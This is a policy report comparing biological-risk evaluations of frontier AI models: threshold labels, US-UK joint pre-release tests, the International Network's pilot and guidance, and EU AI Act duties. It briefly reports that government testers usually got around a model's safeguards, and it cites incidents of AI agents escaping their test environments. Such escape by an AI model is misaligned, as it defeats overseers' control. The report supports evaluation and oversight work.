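Part of this work is to find terms that lack a shared definition. One good candidate is CB2, a label that Meta and Anthropic (which writes it "CB-2") both use for a level of biological danger. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), CB2 concerns the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled actors. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of how models refuse biological requests, Anthropic's CB-2 concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel biological weapons. By these descriptions,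 help with a known but very destructive weapon could count towards Meta's level but not Anthropic's. A regulator who reads that two models are both "below CB2" could easily think they had met the same standard.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues convincingly that evaluators can share a way of describing attackers without agreeing on which attackers matter. Some evaluators may object that they have good reasons for using different threat models and that a shared framework would restrict them. But one evaluator could still assume a complete beginner and another a biology graduate. Readers would at least see that the two tests address different questions, which is often not apparent from the results.

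The group also intends to examine the tests themselves for construct validity, reliability, contamination and saturation. A test is reliable if its scores stay about the same when evaluators repeat the run, use a different grader or substitute a comparable set of questions. Many published tests may do poorly, since Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative.

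The group will not be able to answer all its questions from published work. For example, it wants to know how test scores relate to the findings of uplift studies, but the two main studies of novices differed in both their tasks and their participants, so comparing the papers cannot establish which difference mattered more. The group may outline designs for new studies, which other organisations would have to carry out independently. Biological AI models are also within the group's scope, but so few developers publish any evaluation of them that the group may be able to do little more than list the missing tests.

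In its remaining line of work, the group plans to specify what further evidence or expert review decision-makers need before acting on each type of finding. For a high capability score, they need evidence that the ability would help someone along a real route to misuse. For a safeguard result, they need evidence that it applies to the product the developer will release. For an uplift result, they need some reason to think it holds for people unlike the participants.

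### The planned documents

NTI expects the group to produce four things at first, three of them documents. A research agenda would set priorities among the open questions and might name organisations well placed to work on some of them. A taxonomy would build on existing ones such as the Frontier Model Forum's, which sorts evaluations by method and domain. The new taxonomy would sort them by purpose and by what they test, and would distinguish what an evaluator examined from what the findings can establish.

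The third document is a reporting template, which would have fields for the evaluation's purpose, the system, the procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations, and the decision that the evaluation is supposed to inform. Much of this overlaps with STREAM, and NTI has not explained how the two would fit together. Evaluators may not welcome another form, since Reuel and colleagues blame the work involved for the poor uptake of earlier ones. But NTI describes the aim as a "minimum reporting baseline", so the template may be fairly short.

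### An exercise to find out why evaluators disagree

The fourth and most original product is an exercise in interpretation. All the participants would receive the same finding, real or hypothetical, with stated assumptions, and apply it to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. Where their answers differed, the organisers would try to establish why. NTI distinguishes three possible reasons: participants may interpret the evidence differently, assume different threats or conditions of deployment, or work for organisations with different thresholds and rules for making decisions.

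Participants may disagree about the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs made novices far more accurate on computer-based biology problems. One participant may conclude that AI would help beginners in a laboratory, while another may conclude only that it would help them answer written questions better.

Another pair may interpret the finding in the same way but have different kinds of model in mind, one that people can use only through the developer's service and one whose weights anyone can download. Even participants who agree on all of this may act differently. One company may strengthen its safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out serious uplift, while another may wait for firm evidence of it.

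NTI has not published a procedure for telling these disagreements apart, but the use of stated assumptions suggests one. The organisers could first ask participants only what the finding establishes, before anyone has to defend a decision. They could then ask everyone to accept the same interpretation while keeping their own threat model and assumptions about deployment. In a last round, everyone would use the same threat model and deployment assumptions as well. If the participants then agree, differences in the threat model or deployment assumptions had divided them. If they still disagree, the cause must be their thresholds or decision rules.

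Some simple mathematics shows why it helps to keep these things separate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected yearly harm from one route to misuse as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the value with AI minus the value without it, summed over all the routes. A further multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher than 1 for open weights.

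Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two evaluators agree that a model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. One assumes there is one attempt every ten years, and the other assumes ten a year. The first therefore expects the model to add 0.001 successful attacks a year and the second expects 0.1, a hundredfold difference, although they interpret the test result the same way. Better evidence about how often people attempt attacks might narrow that difference, but further testing of the model would not. Even if they agreed on an estimate, they could still disagree about how much added harm is acceptable.

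Companies' thresholds already differ in ways that could produce this last kind of disagreement. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. A model can therefore reach the first but not the second. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the available evidence was too thin to support a common numerical threshold. The interpretation exercise does not need one, so the group could run it now.

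But participants may struggle to describe their employers' decision rules, because they can discuss only public information and companies publish little about how they use test results to make decisions. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion. A participant whose company relies on an unpublished rule, or decides case by case, may have to answer in general terms. The exercise would then be better at exposing disagreements about evidence and threats than about thresholds.

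### What the rules allow and what they rule out

People join by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list of members. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or where that person works. Separate rules forbid disclosing confidential material. Anything that participants present or discuss must already be lawfully public, and their analysis of methods must stay general. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, laboratory protocols or advice on fixing failed experiments, even with the names removed. The group will not test or certify models, audit companies' safety frameworks, or make release decisions for its members.

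Under these rules, an organisation gives up very little by taking part. Evaluators have commercial, legal and security reasons to keep details to themselves, and the group never asks for those details. A participant can admit that their employer's published benchmark has bad questions, because others may not quote them by name. A company also keeps full control over its own releases. A group with more intrusive rules probably could not have brought Chinese and American evaluators together this quickly.

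The group's main limitation is that it cannot compare private tests. *BioTIER* notes that most leading developers now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. These include some of the tests most relevant to real misuse. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, divides the company's biological evaluations into public and private tests. The private tests target work directly related to harmful biological agents or stand-ins for them. The group can discuss Meta's public tests in detail, but it can consider the private ones only to the extent that Meta has publicly described them.

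Epoch AI found that the public tests are also the ones that have tended to become too easy for leading models. The group could therefore end up carefully comparing tests that no longer have much influence on decisions.

This is less of a problem for the reporting template. A company can state the format of a private test, the number of questions, the reasoning effort and the type of grader without revealing any of the questions. If two companies did this, each could see whether the other's test looked similar enough to be worth comparing. They would have to make the comparison itself outside the template, perhaps through an independent body that both trusted with their questions.

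The ban on testing has a similar effect, because the group can recommend a study to check whether two tests measure the same ability but cannot conduct it. The group also does not plan to certify results, so a regulator who wants to rely on a foreign evaluation will still need another reason to trust the evaluator.

Because the group's membership is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI, CAISI or the largest Chinese developers take part, or whether one of the four jurisdictions supplies most of the participants. The Forum is more open, and NTI names the members who want to highlight their involvement. Who wrote the template will matter, because companies are more likely to adopt one that their competitors helped to draft. Organisations could make their support known by publicly endorsing the finished version, which the published rules do not appear to prevent.

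Anonymity may also limit what the public learns from the interpretation exercise. Participants would find out whether Chinese and American evaluators disagreed, and over what. A summary with the identities removed might show only that some participants disagreed, which would be much less useful to a government deciding how to treat foreign test results.

### What the group had produced by December 2026

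As of December 2026, the group appears to have published none of its four products. The only public documents are the launch announcement and a prospectus setting out the plans and rules. In mid-November, NTI's announcement still described all the work in the future tense and linked to no finished document. NTI has promised to publish methodological findings, voluntary reporting conventions and research priorities, but has given no dates.

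The only agreement on record is the participants' acceptance of the rules on handling information. There is no public sign that they have agreed on a definition of any disputed term, chosen the template's fields or finished comparing two tests. It would be unfair to read much into this after four months, particularly for a group that has to work across four jurisdictions and review its drafts before circulating them. When the template appears, anyone will be able to judge its success without knowing who the members are, by checking whether new reports from American and Chinese developers give the same details, including whether the evaluators set the model's reasoning effort to "high" or "max".

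## Joint work by government AI institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom have cooperated more closely on testing AI than any other pair of governments. Both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and they agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, look into exchanging staff, and share information as far as their laws and contracts allowed. An institute that gets a model under a contract with a company may not be free to share everything it learns.

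The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is now CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards.

### Two tests before release

In late 2024 the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the developers released them. According to their report on the Anthropic model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

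Both reports include only the American institute's biology findings. In each, the British institute states that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gives no reason.

The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical research tasks. It chose five of the eight question sets, with 1,166 questions in all, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The o1 results below come from the second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

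| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the experts | o1 against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better, with software tools | Somewhat weaker, with software tools |
| Planning complex DNA cloning | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single answers |
| Understanding and fixing laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
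| Interpreting figures in papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Interpreting tables in papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The experts had been able to use outside software on the sequence and cloning questions, so the US institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. With these tools, Claude went from doing significantly worse than the experts on the sequence questions to doing slightly better. An institute that tested it without tools would have missed that it had caught up.

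The experts could also skip questions, whereas the models had to choose an answer. To make the comparison fairer, the US institute gave the experts the average score of a random guess for each question they skipped. For example, an expert who got 70 of 100 four-option questions right and skipped 20 would score 75% instead of 70%.

Scores also depended on the number of attempts. On the cloning questions, o1 did worse than the experts when the institute scored single answers, but matched them when the institute scored the most common of 20 answers. Neither result is very precise, because there were only 33 questions.

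When it tested o1, the US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions as open-ended questions. Most models generally did worse on these, which suggests that the answer options had been helping them. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for the length of a piece of DNA 379 units long. Another institute with less strict grading would have reported a higher score for the same answers.

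The US institute drew modest conclusions. Its experts included people from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but the institute tested general research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. It was unsure how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, which the institutes had to work around, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

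Both institutes published their cyber results, which give some idea of what is missing for biology. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model. On the easiest level of the British institute's own set, o1 solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best other model. Only the American results made o1 look like a clear advance. Anyone who had seen just one set of results would have had a misleadingly simple picture of the model, and in biology everyone outside the two governments and the companies has seen just one set.

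Separate tests can also corroborate each other. The US and UK institutes each chose their own attacks on Claude's safeguards, and both could usually get around them, which is stronger evidence that the safeguards were weak than either result alone. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* cautions that jurisdictions, including the US and the UK, differ on what counts as a harmful request, so the two institutes' success rates may not be comparable.

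### A less equal partnership

The o1 report seems to be the last of its kind from the two institutes. In February 2025 the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The American institute became CAISI, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary directed it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

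Companies still work with both the American and British institutes. Microsoft announced agreements with each in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and its British agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. There is also some limited evidence that work on biology continues. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondhand summary of an OpenAI announcement on brainai-pro.pages.dev, mentions joint red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse but does not separate what each institute did.

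The bigger change is that AISI's access to models turned out, in September 2026, to depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that September without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access altogether.

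On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington and the companies to keep AISI's early access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a US reversal, but ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express notes in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The same article notes that the announcement did not specify all the models AISI was testing, though Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

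Even a short wait can affect what UK AISI learns. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing. The first uses automated tests and takes one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. The third can include uplift studies and extensive expert work, and can take several weeks. If AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish, it may have time before release only for the automated tests, and AISI itself says nobody should draw strong conclusions from those alone.

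Cooperation on methods has been steadier. AISI and CAISI published a joint paper in 2026 on how to analyse the logs of AI tests, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to it in its *Best Practice*. Both institutes belong to this Network, where most shared work on methods now happens.

### What ten institutes learned from an easy test

The Network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, observed at the time that it was more of a gathering than an organisation, and had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions.

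Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a test in 14 languages. They knew that at least the first two were probably saturated, but chose them to learn about the process of joint testing.

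Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores for the first two:

| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | Prompting for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples and basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples and basic instructions |
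| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions |

All three institutes used the same general method on the maths problems, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples in their prompts, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answers differently, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed both problems, the three scores were within two points of each other.

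The gap on the reading test had a different explanation. The US team's score was more than nine points above the British one because the team had spent extra time working out how to get the best from the model. Neither team had made a mistake, but the British score was closer to what the model does with simple instructions.

On the third benchmark, which only the US institute ran, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Members concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests, an advantage of working across countries.

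The pilot is encouraging for biology in one respect, because three teams explained a puzzling difference in only a few weeks. But they did so by showing each other everything. The logs of a serious biological test could contain dangerous questions and, worse, a capable model's answers, so institutes would find such logs much harder to exchange.

None of the pilot's benchmarks dealt with biological risk. The Network planned more joint testing, but its public accounts of its work from December 2025 to July 2026 do not mention a joint exercise on biology. Members could have run one privately, but there seems to be no public evidence that the Network has ever compared its members' biological evaluations.

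Governments may prefer to do that in smaller groups. Adan and colleagues suggested that it might be best to share methods for evaluating national security risks only among institutes that have suitable security and whose countries already share intelligence. Britain's agreement with Canada, renewed in October 2026, fits this suggestion. In *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the UK government announced that the two countries' institutes would share information on risks from advanced AI and explore coordinated evaluations. The full statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, adds that sensitive reporting may go through Five Eyes channels, the Five Eyes being the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI also made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in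 May, which the UK government announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but the EU does not. If biological findings are shared mostly through that alliance, the EU's AI Office may not see them, even though it has to supervise companies under the AI Act.

### Agreement on principles

In December 2025 the Network met in San Diego, dropped "Safety" from its name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents these changes as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST describes CAISI's part in the Network in more political terms, saying it is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

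Two months later the Network published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should fit their prompts and settings to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
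- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and design tests with real-world use in mind.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

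These are sensible, and most evaluators would probably have accepted them without a meeting. Several address problems that Reed and colleagues found in companies' 2025 reports, such as poor descriptions of elicitation.

The Network also listed questions its members had not settled, and these matter more for biology. One was whether evaluations should use "risk models", accounts of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. Members had reason to hesitate, since many useful evaluations measure general performance rather than risk, but evaluations of biological misuse seem to need a risk model. AISI itself has argued that without detailed risk modelling it cannot turn evaluation results into assessments of risk.

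Members also had not agreed on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a reporting template should be, how to test whole systems, or what to prioritize when money and staff are short. The working group that NTI and Concordia AI convened has taken on several of these problems, including the template.

### Scoring the same way, prompting differently

The Network completed its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automated grading. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, which was published for comment in early 2026. That gives the United States considerable influence over the common method, although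 the other members had to agree to it.

The two documents still use different terms. The Network writes "capability elicitation" where NIST writes "performance optimisation". The Network also uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks, but acknowledges that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

The guidance's most useful idea is to treat how evaluators score a model's answers separately from how they get the model to produce them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics (instructions for awarding marks) and graders. Otherwise, a difference between two scores may only reflect a difference between the graders. Prompts and settings can vary, depending on what the evaluators want to know.

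If two institutes want to find out the most that each of two models can do on a virology test, they should give each model the prompt that suits it best and have the same grader mark all the answers. A prompt that works well for one model may confuse the other, so using it for both could make the second look weaker than it is. If the institutes wanted to find out whether a particular prompt helps one model more than the other, they would have to give both models that prompt.

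In the pilot, the institutes extracted answers to the maths problems in different ways. This was a scoring problem, and they were right to remove it. They also used different prompts on the reading test, which were legitimate choices that they were right to report.

OpenAI's and SecureBio's versions of the virology test differed in what the model had to do and in what counted as a success. Under the Network's rule, the two organisations should at least have used the same scoring criteria, which in practice would have meant using the same version of the test.

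Differences in effort between institutes are a harder problem. Most biological evaluations are meant to measure the most a model can do, so the rule lets evaluators adapt their prompts, and an institute with more time or skill will tend to get higher scores. Two institutes could both follow the rule on the reading test and still get scores nine points apart. The Network says evaluators should record each change to the prompts, the reason for it and its effect. Readers could then see that one team had tried much harder, but they would have to guess what the other team would have found with the same effort.

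The Network also warns against adjusting prompts on the questions that produce the final score, because the prompts may fit those particular questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of a test for adjustments and reserving 20–30% for the final score. This would leave small biology tests with too few questions for a precise score. LAB-Bench has 33 cloning questions, of which only seven to ten would remain. If a model gets half of eight questions right, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about nine if all 33 questions are used. Two careful institutes could easily report very different scores by chance. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, so about 80 would remain and the standard error would be under six points.

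The Network accepts that the percentages should change with the size of the test, and recommends that evaluators work out in advance how many questions they need. For small tests, the best solution may be to write extra questions for adjusting the prompts, but the guidance doesn't cover how to build tests.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network deliberately limited its first document to the simplest kind of evaluation. It excluded much of what governments need to know about biological risk:

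- **Safeguard tests.** The guidance tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, but does not cover how to test them.
- **Agent tests.** SecureBio's task on getting around the screening of DNA orders is one example. The Network believes that many of its practices apply to agents too, but refers evaluators elsewhere for the additional problems, such as how to design the software around the model.
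- **Uplift studies.** For these, such as Active Site's trial, the Network refers evaluators to RAND.
- **Expert assessment.** Specialists may have to judge whether a system can do a task at a professional level, for example whether its plan for an experiment would work.
- **Interpretation of results.** Two institutes could run the virology test in exactly the same way, get the same score, and have no shared basis for deciding whether it was alarming.

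The guidance covers roughly the first of AISI's three tiers, the quick automated tests that show where to look more closely. It could therefore help institutes agree that a model deserves further investigation, but they have no common guidance on the methods for that investigation.

There is a reasonable case for starting with automated tests. They are probably the first tests that a new evaluator will run, and the pilot showed that even experienced institutes can get them wrong. It also makes sense to agree on how to produce results before agreeing on how to interpret them.

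Members have separately begun work on some of the remaining questions. Singapore's institute published a paper on testing whole systems, Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France's wrote about what to do when resources are limited. France's institute advises evaluators to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light testing. Following this advice in biology would fill one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the company reports.

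The Network plans to focus on agents next. This should help with biological evaluations in which a model uses software to carry out a series of steps. However, AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no plans for guidance on uplift studies or biological safeguards.

### Whether to admit China

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are in the Network, but China is not. Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues considered whether China should be included. China develops some of the most advanced AI outside the United States, and no country is immune to the biological risks that unsafe AI could create. They thought including China could make safety standards more consistent across borders and give the Network more legitimacy. They also thought China seemed willing to take part in international work on AI governance.

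The main objections concern rivalry and security. Institutes may learn details of how a model works, or better ways to bring out its abilities, and a rival could use either to build stronger systems. Some results have implications for national security. Companies that volunteer their models for testing might stop if they thought the findings would be shared more widely. Current members may also be reluctant to work closely with a government they regard as a rival.

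The American position looks firmer now than it did then. CAISI, which tests Chinese models itself, joined in the Network's work partly to "counter authoritarian influence", presumably including China's. CAISI is unlikely to sponsor a Chinese application. Beijing might also have doubts about joining a group that an American agency founded and whose first guidance builds on an American draft, although membership would give it a say in the next guidance.

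The security objection applies much more strongly to some of the Network's work than to the rest, though both sides of this argument tend to treat membership as a single question. The pilot used a model that anyone can download and public benchmarks, and the guidance is also public. A Chinese institute could have contributed to both without seeing an unreleased model or a dangerous question. It might have learned prompting techniques at the weekly meetings, and the reading test showed that these can add several points to a score, but the Network has since published general advice on elicitation.

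If the institutes ran joint biological tests, they would probably need to exchange questions and logs to explain differences between their scores, as they did in the pilot. The American government is very unlikely to share this material with China, given that it reportedly wanted to examine new models before Britain could.

Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise along these lines, with several tiers of membership. Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations could join particular projects as associates or observers, without full access to what the core members share. The Network has not adopted the proposal. The closest existing arrangement is the NTI and Concordia AI group, which is outside the Network and whose conclusions do not bind any government.

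## Evaluation as a legal duty in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU must evaluate it for dangerous abilities, wherever the company is based. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the company must also test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

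The Act does not specify how to test for biological risk. Most of the detail is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Publishing a model's weights under an open licence doesn't exempt the developer. Most biological AI models probably fall outside the duty, because a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences isn't general-purpose. The law therefore does little about the many biology models for which Epoch AI found almost no published risk evaluation.

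The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply.

Every signatory must assess four risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. (The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.) This risk includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do, so it covers a beginner trying to make a known virus as well as a skilled team designing a worse one.

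### One developer's route to the European market

Suppose a company in Seoul has built a model as capable as the leading American ones, has signed the Code, and wants to sell access in the EU.

A signatory first needs a written framework for managing risk. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and show the AI Office an unredacted version. For biological risk, the framework must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards that each tier would require. Each company writes its own tiers, so two signatories could still use the same label, such as "CB2", for different levels of danger, as Meta and Anthropic do.

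Next, the company describes scenarios in which its model could contribute to a biological attack, and tests the model against them. Appendix 3 of the Code requires these tests to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity.** The results must be as accurate as the test setting allows and free from errors of method. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, and precautions to keep test questions out of the training data. Active Site's trial would look weak here, because so few participants finished that it could easily have missed a real benefit.
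- **External validity.** The results must be a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. A company might document how the test differs from real conditions. This is hard in biology, where models that outscored experts on paper made little measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory.
- **Reproducibility.** Other people must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The company can show this by giving its materials securely to the AI Office, so it doesn't have to publish dangerous questions.

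Samwald and colleagues present these ways of showing validity as examples, so a company may choose others.

Appendix 3 also requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation. The testers must have at least the elicitation skills of the attackers in the company's scenarios and the tools that ordinary users will have. If the Seoul company's scenarios include attackers who can retrain a model, its testers should be able to retrain it too. The testers must also check whether safeguards withstand attack, to the extent that the company relies on them to call the model safe.

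The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That would allow a good deal of automated testing and some expert work, but the laboratory work in Active Site's study alone took eight weeks. The Code lists uplift studies as one possible method but doesn't require them, so the Seoul company could comply without measuring whether its model helps a person do laboratory work.

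### When outsiders must test the model

The company must also have independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators need suitable security and expertise in the risk, and must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give them adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The Code allows two exceptions. One applies when the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but still can't appoint anyone qualified. The company may then go ahead, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

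The company can also skip outside testing for biology if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which will usually be one of its own earlier models. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm, and know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

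Benchmark saturation could make this exception too easy to use, because a much more capable model may score about the same as its predecessor. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which arguably excludes saturated ones, and the other conditions should rule out a model that is obviously more capable. But the company makes the initial judgement on whether it meets these requirements.

The AI Office is working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. These criteria could matter a lot in biology, where few groups have the necessary skills and some may depend on developers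 for work.

### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

If the Seoul company decides that the biological risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, it can release the model. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. The Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release. The company must submit a full Model Report by the release date, but it may deliver most of the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

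The Model Report would fill some of the worst gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the companies' 2025 public reports. Under the Code, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of how the model's capabilities were elicited, and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety case would no longer hold. It also gets the scoring method, comparisons with human performance and any available reports by outside evaluators.

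The public gets much less, because a signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Even the AI Office may not see everything, because companies can redact a Model Report where their own country's national security laws require it. An American developer that had tested its model with help from the US government might have to redact some of its most relevant biological results.

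After release, the company must generally update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines its case that the model is safe. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies.

### How the Commission has used its powers

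Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

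The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

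Press accounts sometimes confuse the two kinds of request. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq gives the same number for requests about training data and copyright. It is therefore unclear how many Chinese developers, if any, have had to explain their safety tests.

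etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by the German news site Heise, connects the requests to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Biology doesn't seem to have been the main concern. The questions about independent evaluations could still bring in information about biological tests, and if a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and no fine under these powers appears to have been announced.

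The AI Office has commissioned its own biological tests from the consortium that includes SecureBio. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It isn't publicly known whether the Office has run the new biological tests on any model.

### Who has signed the Code

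Most of the leading American developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for biological evaluation. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

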